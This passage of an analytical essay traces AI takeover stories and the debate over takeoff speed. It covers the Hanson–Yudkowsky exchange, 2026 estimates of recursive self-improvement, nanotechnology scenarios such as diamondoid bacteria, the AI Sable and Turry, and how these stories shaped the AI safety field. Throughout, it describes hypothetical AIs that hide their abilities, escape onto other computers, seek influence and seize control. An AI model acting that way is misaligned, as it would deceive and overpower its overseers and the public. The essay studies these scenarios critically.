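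The equation doesn't predict recalcitrance, but Bostrom gave reasons to think it might be low when AI reaches human level. For example, developers might be missing only one key insight and already have plenty of computers to run the finished program. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

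Intelligence also has no natural unit. If *I* doubles every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so someone who measured the same machine on a logarithmic scale would report steady progress. The equation is useful only when *I* stands for something people can measure, such as the amount of research a system can do.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They already knew each other's views. Both men appear in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, which collects messages from the Extropians mailing list.

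Hanson pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously twice before, with farming and with industry, and he estimated that after a third such change the world economy might double every week to every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about who would get that growth. Yudkowsky thought that one AI in one laboratory could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected thousands of firms to improve AI together, buying and copying one another's innovations, so that no single project would get far ahead.

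Hanson's main reason was that useful minds need a great deal of knowledge, which builds up in many small pieces that spread. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who co-invented the mouse. Engelbart's team built tools to make themselves better at building tools, the loop Good described. The tools were excellent, but the team did not take over even the computer industry.

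Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements, whereas Engelbart's brain stayed the same. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission, and then it grew by itself. He also argued from evolution that a modest change in design might produce a huge change in power. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same parts, but only humans have gone to the moon.

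Neither man predicted modern AI very well. Language models need an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies compete closely to build the best ones, which fits Hanson's picture. But the same general training method produces systems that can write code, translate and prove theorems, which fits Yudkowsky's view that one good design can do many things. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the question as what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming smarter, and he described this as an open problem.

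### What counts as slow

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined the disputed terms in a way that people could check. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. World output has lately grown by around 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

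Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely useful AI, somebody will build a slightly less useful one, and businesses will put it to work. The world will therefore already be full of powerful AI by the time a superintelligence is possible. In response to the point about chimpanzees, he argued that human technology could appear abruptly because it was a side effect of evolutionary selection for other things. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model more useful than the last, which should leave fewer sudden jumps.

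The speed of takeoff matters to these stories because in a slow takeoff the AI has rivals nearly as good as itself, and people have had some practice with weaker AIs that misbehaved. In a fast takeoff, the world has had little time to change before it faces a superintelligence.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. Whether an AI project gets one depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Suppose two projects are on the same growth curve, with one six months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 41% more able than its rival. If ability doubles every week, six months is 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as able.

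Theft, copying and published research all shorten leads. Bostrom also considered whether the leader would use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not try to conquer the world. He thought an AI would be less likely to hold back, because it might lack many of the things that restrain governments, such as divided leadership and moral scruples. But the American case also shows that one overwhelming weapon does not guarantee an easy victory, since an occupier needs soldiers, supplies and local cooperation.

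### Estimates of the feedback loop in 2026

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, so Good's loop is no longer hypothetical. Two papers from September 2026 examine whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat the intelligence explosion much as Yudkowsky treated Fermi's reactor. Better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. If a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through all the steps of the loop, to more than a 1% rise in the rate of further improvement, progress accelerates without any extra researchers or computers. If it leads to exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it leads to less, growth gradually fizzles out. They point out that Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could keep that rise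 below 1%.

They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough estimates, raising the score by one point through better algorithms alone requires a gain of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency. They assume that this gain takes 15% more research effort, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

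To estimate how much a point has been worth, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with a later Anthropic model that scored 16 points higher. Anthropic staff had reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But they also think the value of a point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

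In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, a much lower bar than infinite growth.

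Their more dramatic figures assume that AI has fully automated its own research. A single leading company's computers might then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Estimates from three areas of AI research suggest that each 1% increase in research effort has produced gains of 1.2% to 1.9%. If those returns continued and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

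Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Good ideas may become harder to find. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same machines. Training data may run short, and some research tasks may resist automation. A large training run can take three months or more, however clever its designers are. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and they found no direct evidence either way on slow processes such as training runs.

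### Inside Anthropic

The most important new evidence since then came on 5 November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded from well-specified tests that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

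Forecasters reacted strongly. In August, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will have AI researchers in 2027 so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below 50% and thinks that some people are overreacting.

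Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, has also changed his mind about how soon this could happen. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes this view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then took off, the takeoff would probably count as fast by his definition.

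Doubled speed doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, because a company can speed up for a while by spending more, even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a process that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary acceleration at first, as the systems in the table above do after six months.

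In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam offers contrary evidence from inside OpenAI and Google. Using data on how their staff use AI, he finds that it can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam and METR could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving code against a clear score, from broad ones, and they expect any acceleration to start with the narrow ones. An AI that made rapid progress on its own benchmarks might be no better at running a company or fighting a war.

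The evidence for Good's loop is now much better than it was when people told these stories, but it does not support an intelligence explosion over a weekend. Even in the optimistic calculation by Chan and colleagues, a tenfold speed-up takes a year and a half after full automation. That is fast enough to overwhelm governments, but a laboratory could still notice the change.

### From assemblers to Sable

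A superintelligence that existed only as software would need a way to act in the physical world. The stories usually borrow one from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that would build objects by guiding other molecules into place. Some could build copies of themselves. Drexler calculated that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours.

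In Drexler's most famous disaster scenario, self-copying machines get loose, outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, without any hostile mind directing them. This became known as "grey goo". In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing wouldn't require machines that could survive and multiply in the wild, so nobody would need to build anything capable of such an accident.

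In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, an AI is in charge of the nanotechnology. The overnight takeover story takes from it the emailed DNA sequences and the unsuspecting helper who mixes the vials. In his account, the AI needs no other people after this helper. He reasoned that a mind working at very high speed would find human hands almost unbearably slow, so it would want fast tools of its own as early as possible.

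Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, has four phases. First, people do most of the work on the AI. Second, the AI becomes better than they are at AI design and goes through an intelligence explosion. Third, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and perhaps escaping onto other computers. Fourth, it acts openly, and it might start by killing everyone with weapons that self-replicating machinery has placed around the world. Bostrom added that an AI confident of winning might not attack people directly. They could instead die because it had covered the planet with factories and power plants.

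Yudkowsky updated his story in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published online in 2022. The AI again gets an unwitting human to help with the first step, but this time the result is "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. They multiply, spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

The plot of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is much slower. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable realizes that it wants things its makers don't want it to have. It hides this, escapes, earns money and recruits people, most of whom don't know what they are working for. It puts off making a smarter successor because it can't yet be sure the successor would share its goals.

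Sable then releases a plague. The survivors need AI to find treatments and do the work of the dead, so they build it more computers and robots. Sable becomes a true superintelligence with molecular machinery only late in the story, and the remaining people die as it converts the Earth to its own uses. The authors present this as one way it could happen, not as a forecast.

### What nanotechnology does in the plot

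An AI runs on chips that it can't make itself. Chip factories need electricity, pure chemicals, replacement parts and thousands of skilled workers, and those workers need food, roads and hospitals. If a superintelligence killed everyone today, the power would fail and the AI would soon stop running. Nanotechnology solves this problem by giving the AI an industry that fits in a beaker and grows by itself. The AI then doesn't need factories run by people or human allies who might betray it, and it doesn't have to spend years on preparations that somebody could notice.

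Machines that copy themselves quickly could save an AI years. Suppose an AI controls a million general-purpose robots and wants eight billion, one to replace each living person. That requires about 13 doublings, which would take 13 years if the robots and their factories doubled in number every year, but less than four hours for machines that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds.

Without nanotechnology, the AI has to get people to build its industry, as it does in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, by which time it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Sable also relies on human builders for most of its story. In both plots, people pay for the robots and switch them on, and the story still ends in catastrophe.

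The arguments that an AI might want power and might hide its aims until it could win don't depend on nanotechnology. An AI could also win by other means. Bostrom himself mentioned that it could take over political processes, manipulate financial markets or break into existing weapons. Cold Takes' case for AIs that win by sheer numbers doesn't require any new physics either.

An AI that needs robots could not take over in a single night. It would have to wait for the robots to be built, and people could count the factories. It may also have to share the world with other AIs for years, which makes a single winner less likely. As long as it needs human workers, it has a reason to keep them alive, though it could still control them. People might not use the extra time well. A society that depended on AI for food and medicine might see the danger and still decide that switching the machines off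 would do too much harm.

### Fat fingers and diamondoid bacteria

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's assemblers could never work. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections. An assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms around the place where it was building, and there would be no room for them, because the fingers would be made of atoms too. The atoms it picked up would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them.

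Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that handle atoms one by one. His machines would hold larger reactive molecules in the right position so that they reacted through ordinary chemistry. Cells already contain a machine of roughly this kind, the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining small molecules in a set order. In a published exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the sorts of material found in living things. He argued that machines working the same way couldn't make steel or silicon chips, and asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

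Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was fair, and an experiment was more likely to answer it than another letter. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and it recommended experiments.

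In a 2023 essay, a physicist who writes under the name titotal revisited diamondoid bacteria and could find no scientific work under that name. The nearest real field is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aims to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms with a very fine tip. Only a few researchers had ever worked on it, mostly in computer simulations, and the experiments had not come close to building a machine. He also argued that an AI couldn't solve these problems by reasoning alone. Accurate simulations of such reactions take huge amounts of computing power, and their results are uncertain enough that somebody has to check them in a laboratory. An AI would need many experiments, which take time and are hard to hide.

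Defenders of the story reply that a field with a few researchers and little money doesn't show much about what a superintelligence could achieve with a great deal of both. They add that the machines needn't be made of diamondoid. Bacteria already copy themselves, run on ordinary chemicals and spread around the world, so self-copying molecular machinery is possible, and an AI could start from biology. These are good replies to the claim that every kind of nanotechnology is impossible, but they don't help much with titotal's point about experiments, which applies to biology as well. An AI could need fewer trials than people do, but the overnight story requires it to get everything right with almost none.

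Chan and colleagues, citing Drexler, still list the earlier arrival of atom-by-atom manufacturing among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion. They also warn that even AI that is better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time and somebody has to set up supplies of specialised materials.

### What AlphaFold shows

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI first has to solve the protein folding problem. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. At the time, scientists usually needed months of laboratory work to find the shape of one protein. Some critics doubted that even a superintelligence could work out these shapes by calculation alone.

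In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods do. It was not a superintelligence and couldn't hold a conversation or make a plan. Yudkowsky has cited it against his old critics, and he is right that they were too confident about what machines couldn't do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which sets out the institute's current case, also cites protein structure prediction, as one of several tasks in which AI spent little or no time at the level of the best humans before passing them.

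But AlphaFold also counts against the story it supposedly vindicates, in which a single AI makes the breakthrough in secret and nobody else has it. AlphaFold was a narrow tool with no aims of its own. The company that built it entered it in a public competition and later gave away predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The ability arrived well before superintelligence and was shared with everybody, much as Hanson would have expected.

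AlphaFold also learned from the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins, which scientists had worked out in laboratories over about fifty years. Its success is evidence that a machine can learn an enormous amount from existing experiments, but not that it can do without them. No comparable collection exists for diamond-like machines, because nobody has built any. The AI in the story would also have to do more than predict the shapes of natural proteins. It would have to design new ones that work together as a machine the first time somebody mixes them.

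### The example as a lower bound

Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology story a "lower-bound" model of what a superintelligence could do. He doesn't claim that an AI would use this plan. He argues that a smarter mind would find a better one, and that attacking the details is therefore a waste of time. The usual comparison is with playing a leading chess program, where a person can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of the program's moves.

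The diamondoid bacteria example sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if such bacteria are feasible. If they aren't, the argument rests on the general claim that so intelligent a mind would find some way to win. That claim may well be true, but the example would not be evidence for it.

Having many possible plans raises the chance that at least one will work, but by less if the plans can fail for the same reason. Suppose there are ten, each with a 20% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if they all depend on the same thing, such as a way to keep the power on after people are gone, they may all fail together, and the probability could be close to 20%. Critics of nanotechnology are in effect asking whether the other plans share its problems.

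The chess comparison has a similar weakness, because a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent. If it started with only its king and pawns, a decent club player would beat it, however much better its moves were. Intelligence is an enormous advantage, but how much of it an AI needs to win depends on its starting position, and an AI in a sealed laboratory would start with very few resources.

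MIRI's current case depends less on any particular scenario. *The Problem* claims in its opening summary that AI won't stop at human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, and that building one would therefore be lethally dangerous. The summary doesn't name a weapon, and Ajeya Cotra of METR was similarly unspecific in November about what she expected from a rapid feedback loop. According to Mother Jones, she thinks the resulting AIs could "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily overpower human civilization.

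This makes the case harder to attack, since no chemist can show that a weapon wouldn't work if nobody has described it, but it also makes it harder to say what people should watch for. They can still observe the AI's starting position, which has changed since 2008. Yudkowsky's AI had an internet connection and one gullible helper. Today's AIs write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the more power stations and robot factories people connect to such systems, the less a hostile AI would have to invent.

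## How these stories became the default and drew people into the field

A default story is the one people assume when they haven't been given another. Anyone with a different view has to set that story aside before others will understand them. A story can be the default even if most people don't believe it. A researcher may think an overnight takeover is very unlikely and still find that her relatives picture one whenever she mentions her job.

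If these stories were the default from 2003 to 2018, people who worried about AI for other reasons would have had to start by explaining that they meant something else. There is good evidence that they did, though much of it comes from a small group of people recalling the period later.

### The original argument

In January 2019, Richard Ngo went to a conference on beneficial AI and was struck by how much people's reasons for concern varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he sorted them into six arguments and said that a person could believe any one of them without the others. The first combines the old stories into one in which a superintelligence maximizes a utility function that leaves out most of what people value, becomes more intelligent too quickly for anyone to correct it, and seizes control. Ngo calls this the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom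 when they founded the field, and he thinks most of the other arguments grew out of it in some way.

Some other arguments for worrying about AI are very different from the paperclip story. One is that companies that take time to align their AIs will lose to companies that don't, so most of the world's resources will gradually pass to AIs that don't prioritise human values. Another is that nobody's values would stay sound through a billion years of absolute power, so an AI that faithfully carried out one good person's wishes might still produce a terrible outcome.

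Ngo had come across several lines of thought before the conference but had taken them for aspects of the same idea. This is the best evidence in his essay that there was a default story, because people who know one story well tend to interpret other worries as versions of it.

Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), describes a similar change. He argues that the "early arguments", and *Superintelligence* in particular, depend on a sudden jump in AI ability. Without the jump, no single AI could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and people could correct a misaligned AI by trial and error. Several later arguments don't depend on the jump, but he found that people had generally set them out in less detail.

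Garfinkel called the older arguments "classic" when he spoke to Lempel and colleagues, and said there was very little writing on the subject apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. That would help explain how their version became the default, since a newcomer who wanted a complete argument had few other places to find one.

These accounts share a weakness. They all date from 2019 or 2020, and people presenting something new have a reason to describe the old view as what everybody used to think. Adamczewski and Garfinkel also worked at the institute that Bostrom directed, where his book was bound to seem central. Their accounts are good evidence of what people there assumed, but not of what computer scientists elsewhere, such as in Toronto or Beijing, believed.

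Writers continued to set the early takeover stories aside after this period. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that many scenarios in the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, assume AI of at least human level. It grants that some of these risks deserve attention, then makes its own case about weaker systems that already exist.

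### Christiano's slow failure

Paul Christiano opens *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, by describing a "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He says that failure will probably look different. By 2019 the default story was evidently cruder than the one in Bostrom's book, where the AI is not malicious.

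Christiano's alternative has two parts. In the first, people lose control gradually, with no single moment of attack. Trial and error, which machine learning makes far more powerful, works well for goals that people can measure over short periods but much less well for goals that are hard to measure. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime, for example, but reported crime also falls if the force hides its failures and discourages complaints. Companies pursue profit in the same way, and investors own more and more on paper while having less and less effect on the world.

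For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand, so they use more machines to fix it, and these pursue measurable goals of their own. People really are getting richer during this time, so intelligent observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

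The second part, which Christiano called "going out with a bang", is about AIs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gets more. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for such an AI. These systems make themselves useful throughout the economy until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures, and the AIs stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from the collapse.

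In Christiano's "bang" scenario, many systems make a treacherous turn instead of one. He also conceded that if AI improved fast enough, he would expect something more like what he called "the caricature", with the same problems arising inside a single laboratory. He kept much of the earlier stories' mechanism but changed the setting, the speed and the number of AIs.

Some readers missed this. Vox's account of Christiano's essay emphasised human irrelevance and machines that are good at persuading people, and left the impression that nobody would be fighting robot armies. Christiano later said that robot armies were an important aspect of the second part, and that he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. Because he had opened by rejecting the stereotype, readers could easily conclude that he had rejected everything in it. Another reader worried that any vivid story about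 one risk, including Christiano's, would stick in people's minds until they thought it was the only risk.

### Work that did without the stories

The main counterexample from the period is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in June 2016. Christiano was a co-author, and most of the authors worked at Google or OpenAI. The paper is about accidents in ordinary machine learning, and its main example is a cleaning robot. It discusses how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase to cross the room faster, or from covering its own camera so that it sees no mess. None of the paper's examples involve deaths, and a graduate student could start work on its problems right away.

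But the introduction does mention superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. It says that researchers can discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. The paper shows that by 2016 people could do respected work on AI safety without these stories, but even it had to set them aside first, because readers were expected to have them in mind.

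Bostrom's own *Superintelligence* is a different kind of counterexample, because it has a chapter on a world in which many AIs compete and none of them wins. He compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, once tractors and cars could do their work more cheaply. If people can copy digital workers at will, wages fall to the cost of running one. Competition might even produce a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. These scenarios are quite close to the slow failures that people later presented as alternatives to his book, which readers evidently remembered mainly for its story of a single AI taking over.

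Funders also wanted broader terms. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. He defined the subject as "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition doesn't require a single AI, a sudden jump or a hostile goal.

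On balance, the stories were the default among people who thought about human extinction, from about the time Yudkowsky and Bostrom began writing about it. Researchers who worked on practical machine learning safety saw the stories more as something to apologise for. There is much less evidence about what the public assumed before 2014.

### What researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. They received 75 replies and published the results in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* contrasts the survey with earlier ones, which asked wider groups of AI experts how likely a catastrophe was and might have missed people who thought the question stupid. Clarke and his colleagues instead asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe,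 and to divide the probability among the ways it could have happened.

The "Superintelligence" option described a single AI, hostile to human interests, that quickly became able to dominate the world. Two more options came from the two halves of Christiano's essay, which was then less than a year and a half old. The remaining two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI, and a box was provided for anything else.

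The median respondent gave each of the five named scenarios between 10% and 12.5%, and gave 20% to "other scenarios", so the old story was no more popular than the other four. Individual respondents disagreed a great deal, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

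The survey also asked how people's views had changed. Of those who replied, 69% said they now gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. That fits the idea that it used to be the default and later became less dominant. But they may have lowered their estimates without finding a flaw in the scenario. Someone who knows of only two routes to catastrophe and thinks them equally likely will give each 50%. If they later hear of three more that seem just as likely, they will give each 20%.

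Even though they were specialists writing a neutral questionnaire, Clarke and his colleagues gave their first scenario the title of Bostrom's book. In a footnote, they wrote that the book describes many scenarios and that they had probably been wrong to name one of them after it, but they thought this was the one most people remembered.

### From mailing lists to LessWrong

The stories first reached readers of the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, mostly programmers, students and others already excited about future technology. A few of them gave money or time to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013. But the paperclip story can't have been why the institute was founded. Yudkowsky and two supporters started it in 2000, three years before the earliest known written version of the story, and their original aim was to build a superintelligence sooner.

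Yudkowsky's essays then moved to a blog and, in 2009, to LessWrong. They reached many more people there, but most of the essays were about how to reason well, and the paperclip maximizer was one example among many. Some readers arrived through his Harry Potter fan fiction, which doesn't contain an AI. Scott Alexander surveyed the forum's readers in 2011 and 2012 and asked which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out most of humanity. An engineered pandemic came first in both years, ahead of unfriendly AI. Most respondents chose something other than AI, even though they had probably encountered the paperclip story more often than any other group.

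A smaller number of readers changed what they did with their lives because of the essays. Jaan Tallinn read them, met Yudkowsky, and became one of the field's most important donors. In an exchange published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Tallinn praised the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, as a place for discussing and spreading these ideas. He also quoted a Google researcher who had told AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

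The Summit recruited people to safety, but it also helped fund AI development. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the 2010 meeting to get to know the investor Peter Thiel, who then put money into their new company, DeepMind. Legg had thought seriously about the danger for years, but he was also trying to build the kind of AI these stories describe.

Other readers took the ideas seriously but kept quiet about it. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik recalls reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2005 and assuming, as his friends did, that Kurzweil was crazy. He took Bostrom and Yudkowsky more seriously after discovering them in 2006. He began to follow the Singularity Institute but was still embarrassed to mention it.

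### *Superintelligence*, Musk and Puerto Rico

Bostrom's book made the subject easier to bring up. Oxford University Press published it in 2014, it sold well, and Bostrom wrote as a careful philosopher who kept raising objections to his own arguments. That August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and said that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His message reached millions of people, though most presumably did not act on it.

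In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, which several leading researchers signed. Days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied for its grants that year, and 37 received one.

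The paperclip story may have persuaded Musk to fund research grants, but it is hard to say that it drew the applicants into the field. Many were established academics who already worked on related problems and now had a new source of funding. The winning projects included ways for AI systems to explain their decisions and studies of how to keep weapons under human control. A professor could work on either without having a view on the paperclip maximizer.

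Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also praised the book. In a blog post of February 2015, he wrote that a machine that didn't care about people and wiped them out in pursuit of some other goal was a greater danger than an evil one, which is the argument the paperclip story illustrates. He and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December. Critics have since accused AI companies of using such stories to attract staff, but Altman had adopted the argument before OpenAI existed.

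### Turry

Tim Urban's version probably reached the most ordinary readers. In January 2015 he published a long, two-part introduction to superintelligence on Wait But Why, his popular blog illustrated with stick figures. The second part tells the story of Turry, an AI with a robot arm. A small start-up builds Turry to write notes, in convincing human handwriting, saying that the company loves its customers. Turry's programmed goal is to write as many notes as it can, as quickly and accurately as it can.

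Turry improves steadily, and its builders are delighted. One day it asks for access to a larger collection of everyday human language. The company has a rule against connecting such a system to the internet, but its rivals are close behind, so the engineers connect Turry for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth suddenly dies. Turry dismantles the planet and starts turning it into paper, pens and notes about how much the company loves its customers.

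Urban combined all three stories. Turry has a goal like the paperclip maximizer's, hides its intelligence until it is ready, and kills everyone with nanotechnology it prepared in secret. Because engineers wrote Turry's goal, readers also learned the version in which the AI pursues the goal it was given, which invites the same easy objection that nobody would build such a thing. People who later read Yudkowsky's complaints about the paperclip factory version had probably already seen it, or something very like it, in a popular account such as Urban's.

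Little is known about what Urban's readers did next. People who work on AI safety sometimes mention the post as the first thing they read on the subject, but there is no record of the millions who read it and did nothing more. Even a tiny effect could have mattered, because the field was small. If a million people read about Turry and one in 10,000 eventually began working on AI safety, that would be 100 people. Five years after the post, Clarke and his colleagues could find only 135 prominent researchers to survey.

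### The story or the people who told it

Surveys don't show how much the stories did to draw people into the field. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, regularly asks members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, how they first heard of it and what got them involved. Common answers include friends, books, websites such as LessWrong, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. These answers don't show what persuaded people. Someone who chose "book" may have been moved by the paperclips, the chapter on many AIs, or an Oxford professor's willingness to put his name to it.

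Such surveys also reach only people who joined the field. If the paperclip story attracted 50 readers and put off 500 who would have listened to something more sober, a survey would include only the 50.

Adamczewski complained that it wasn't always clear which argument actually motivated people in the field. When Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, reviewed Adamczewski's essay, he said his own main reason was that AI would have a huge impact and it was worth trying to make that impact good. Another reader thought that many people who cared about the sudden jump considered it less than 50% likely, perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. Both reasons rest on weaker claims than any of the stories do.

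Ngo suggested several explanations for the change in arguments in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. One was that the founders had never changed their minds, but their original arguments had attracted new people who disagreed with those arguments and came up with their own. This is a guess, though it fits the 69% in the survey who had lowered their estimate and were still in the field. Other explanations also fit. For example, the same people might have come for the community and stayed for the technical problems.

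Ngo acknowledged in the essay that the field had kept its conclusion while its reasons changed, which could mean that its members had wanted the conclusion all along. He thought this was only weak evidence against them, and compared them to people who might have worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s. Some would have feared deliberate use, and others an accident or a chain reaction much larger than expected. Some of these fears now look silly, but these people would still have been right to worry.

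The most plausible account is that the stories worked as an introduction. They were short enough to retell easily and strange enough to remember, and they led some listeners to a forum or a book with an actual argument in it. A few of those listeners then became researchers through friends, jobs and grants. Garfinkel pointed out that the arguments had by then redirected millions of dollars and many careers, and he was troubled by how few sceptics had examined them closely. If the stories were mainly an introduction, this lack of scrutiny is easier to understand, because those who joined for the people or the technical work had no particular reason to check the story that first caught their attention.

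### Karnofsky changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was one sceptic who did examine these stories. He first met the idea in 2007 and found it partly intriguing and partly senseless. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money. Donors kept asking about the institute, and in May 2012 he published a long explanation on LessWrong, a forum used by its supporters.

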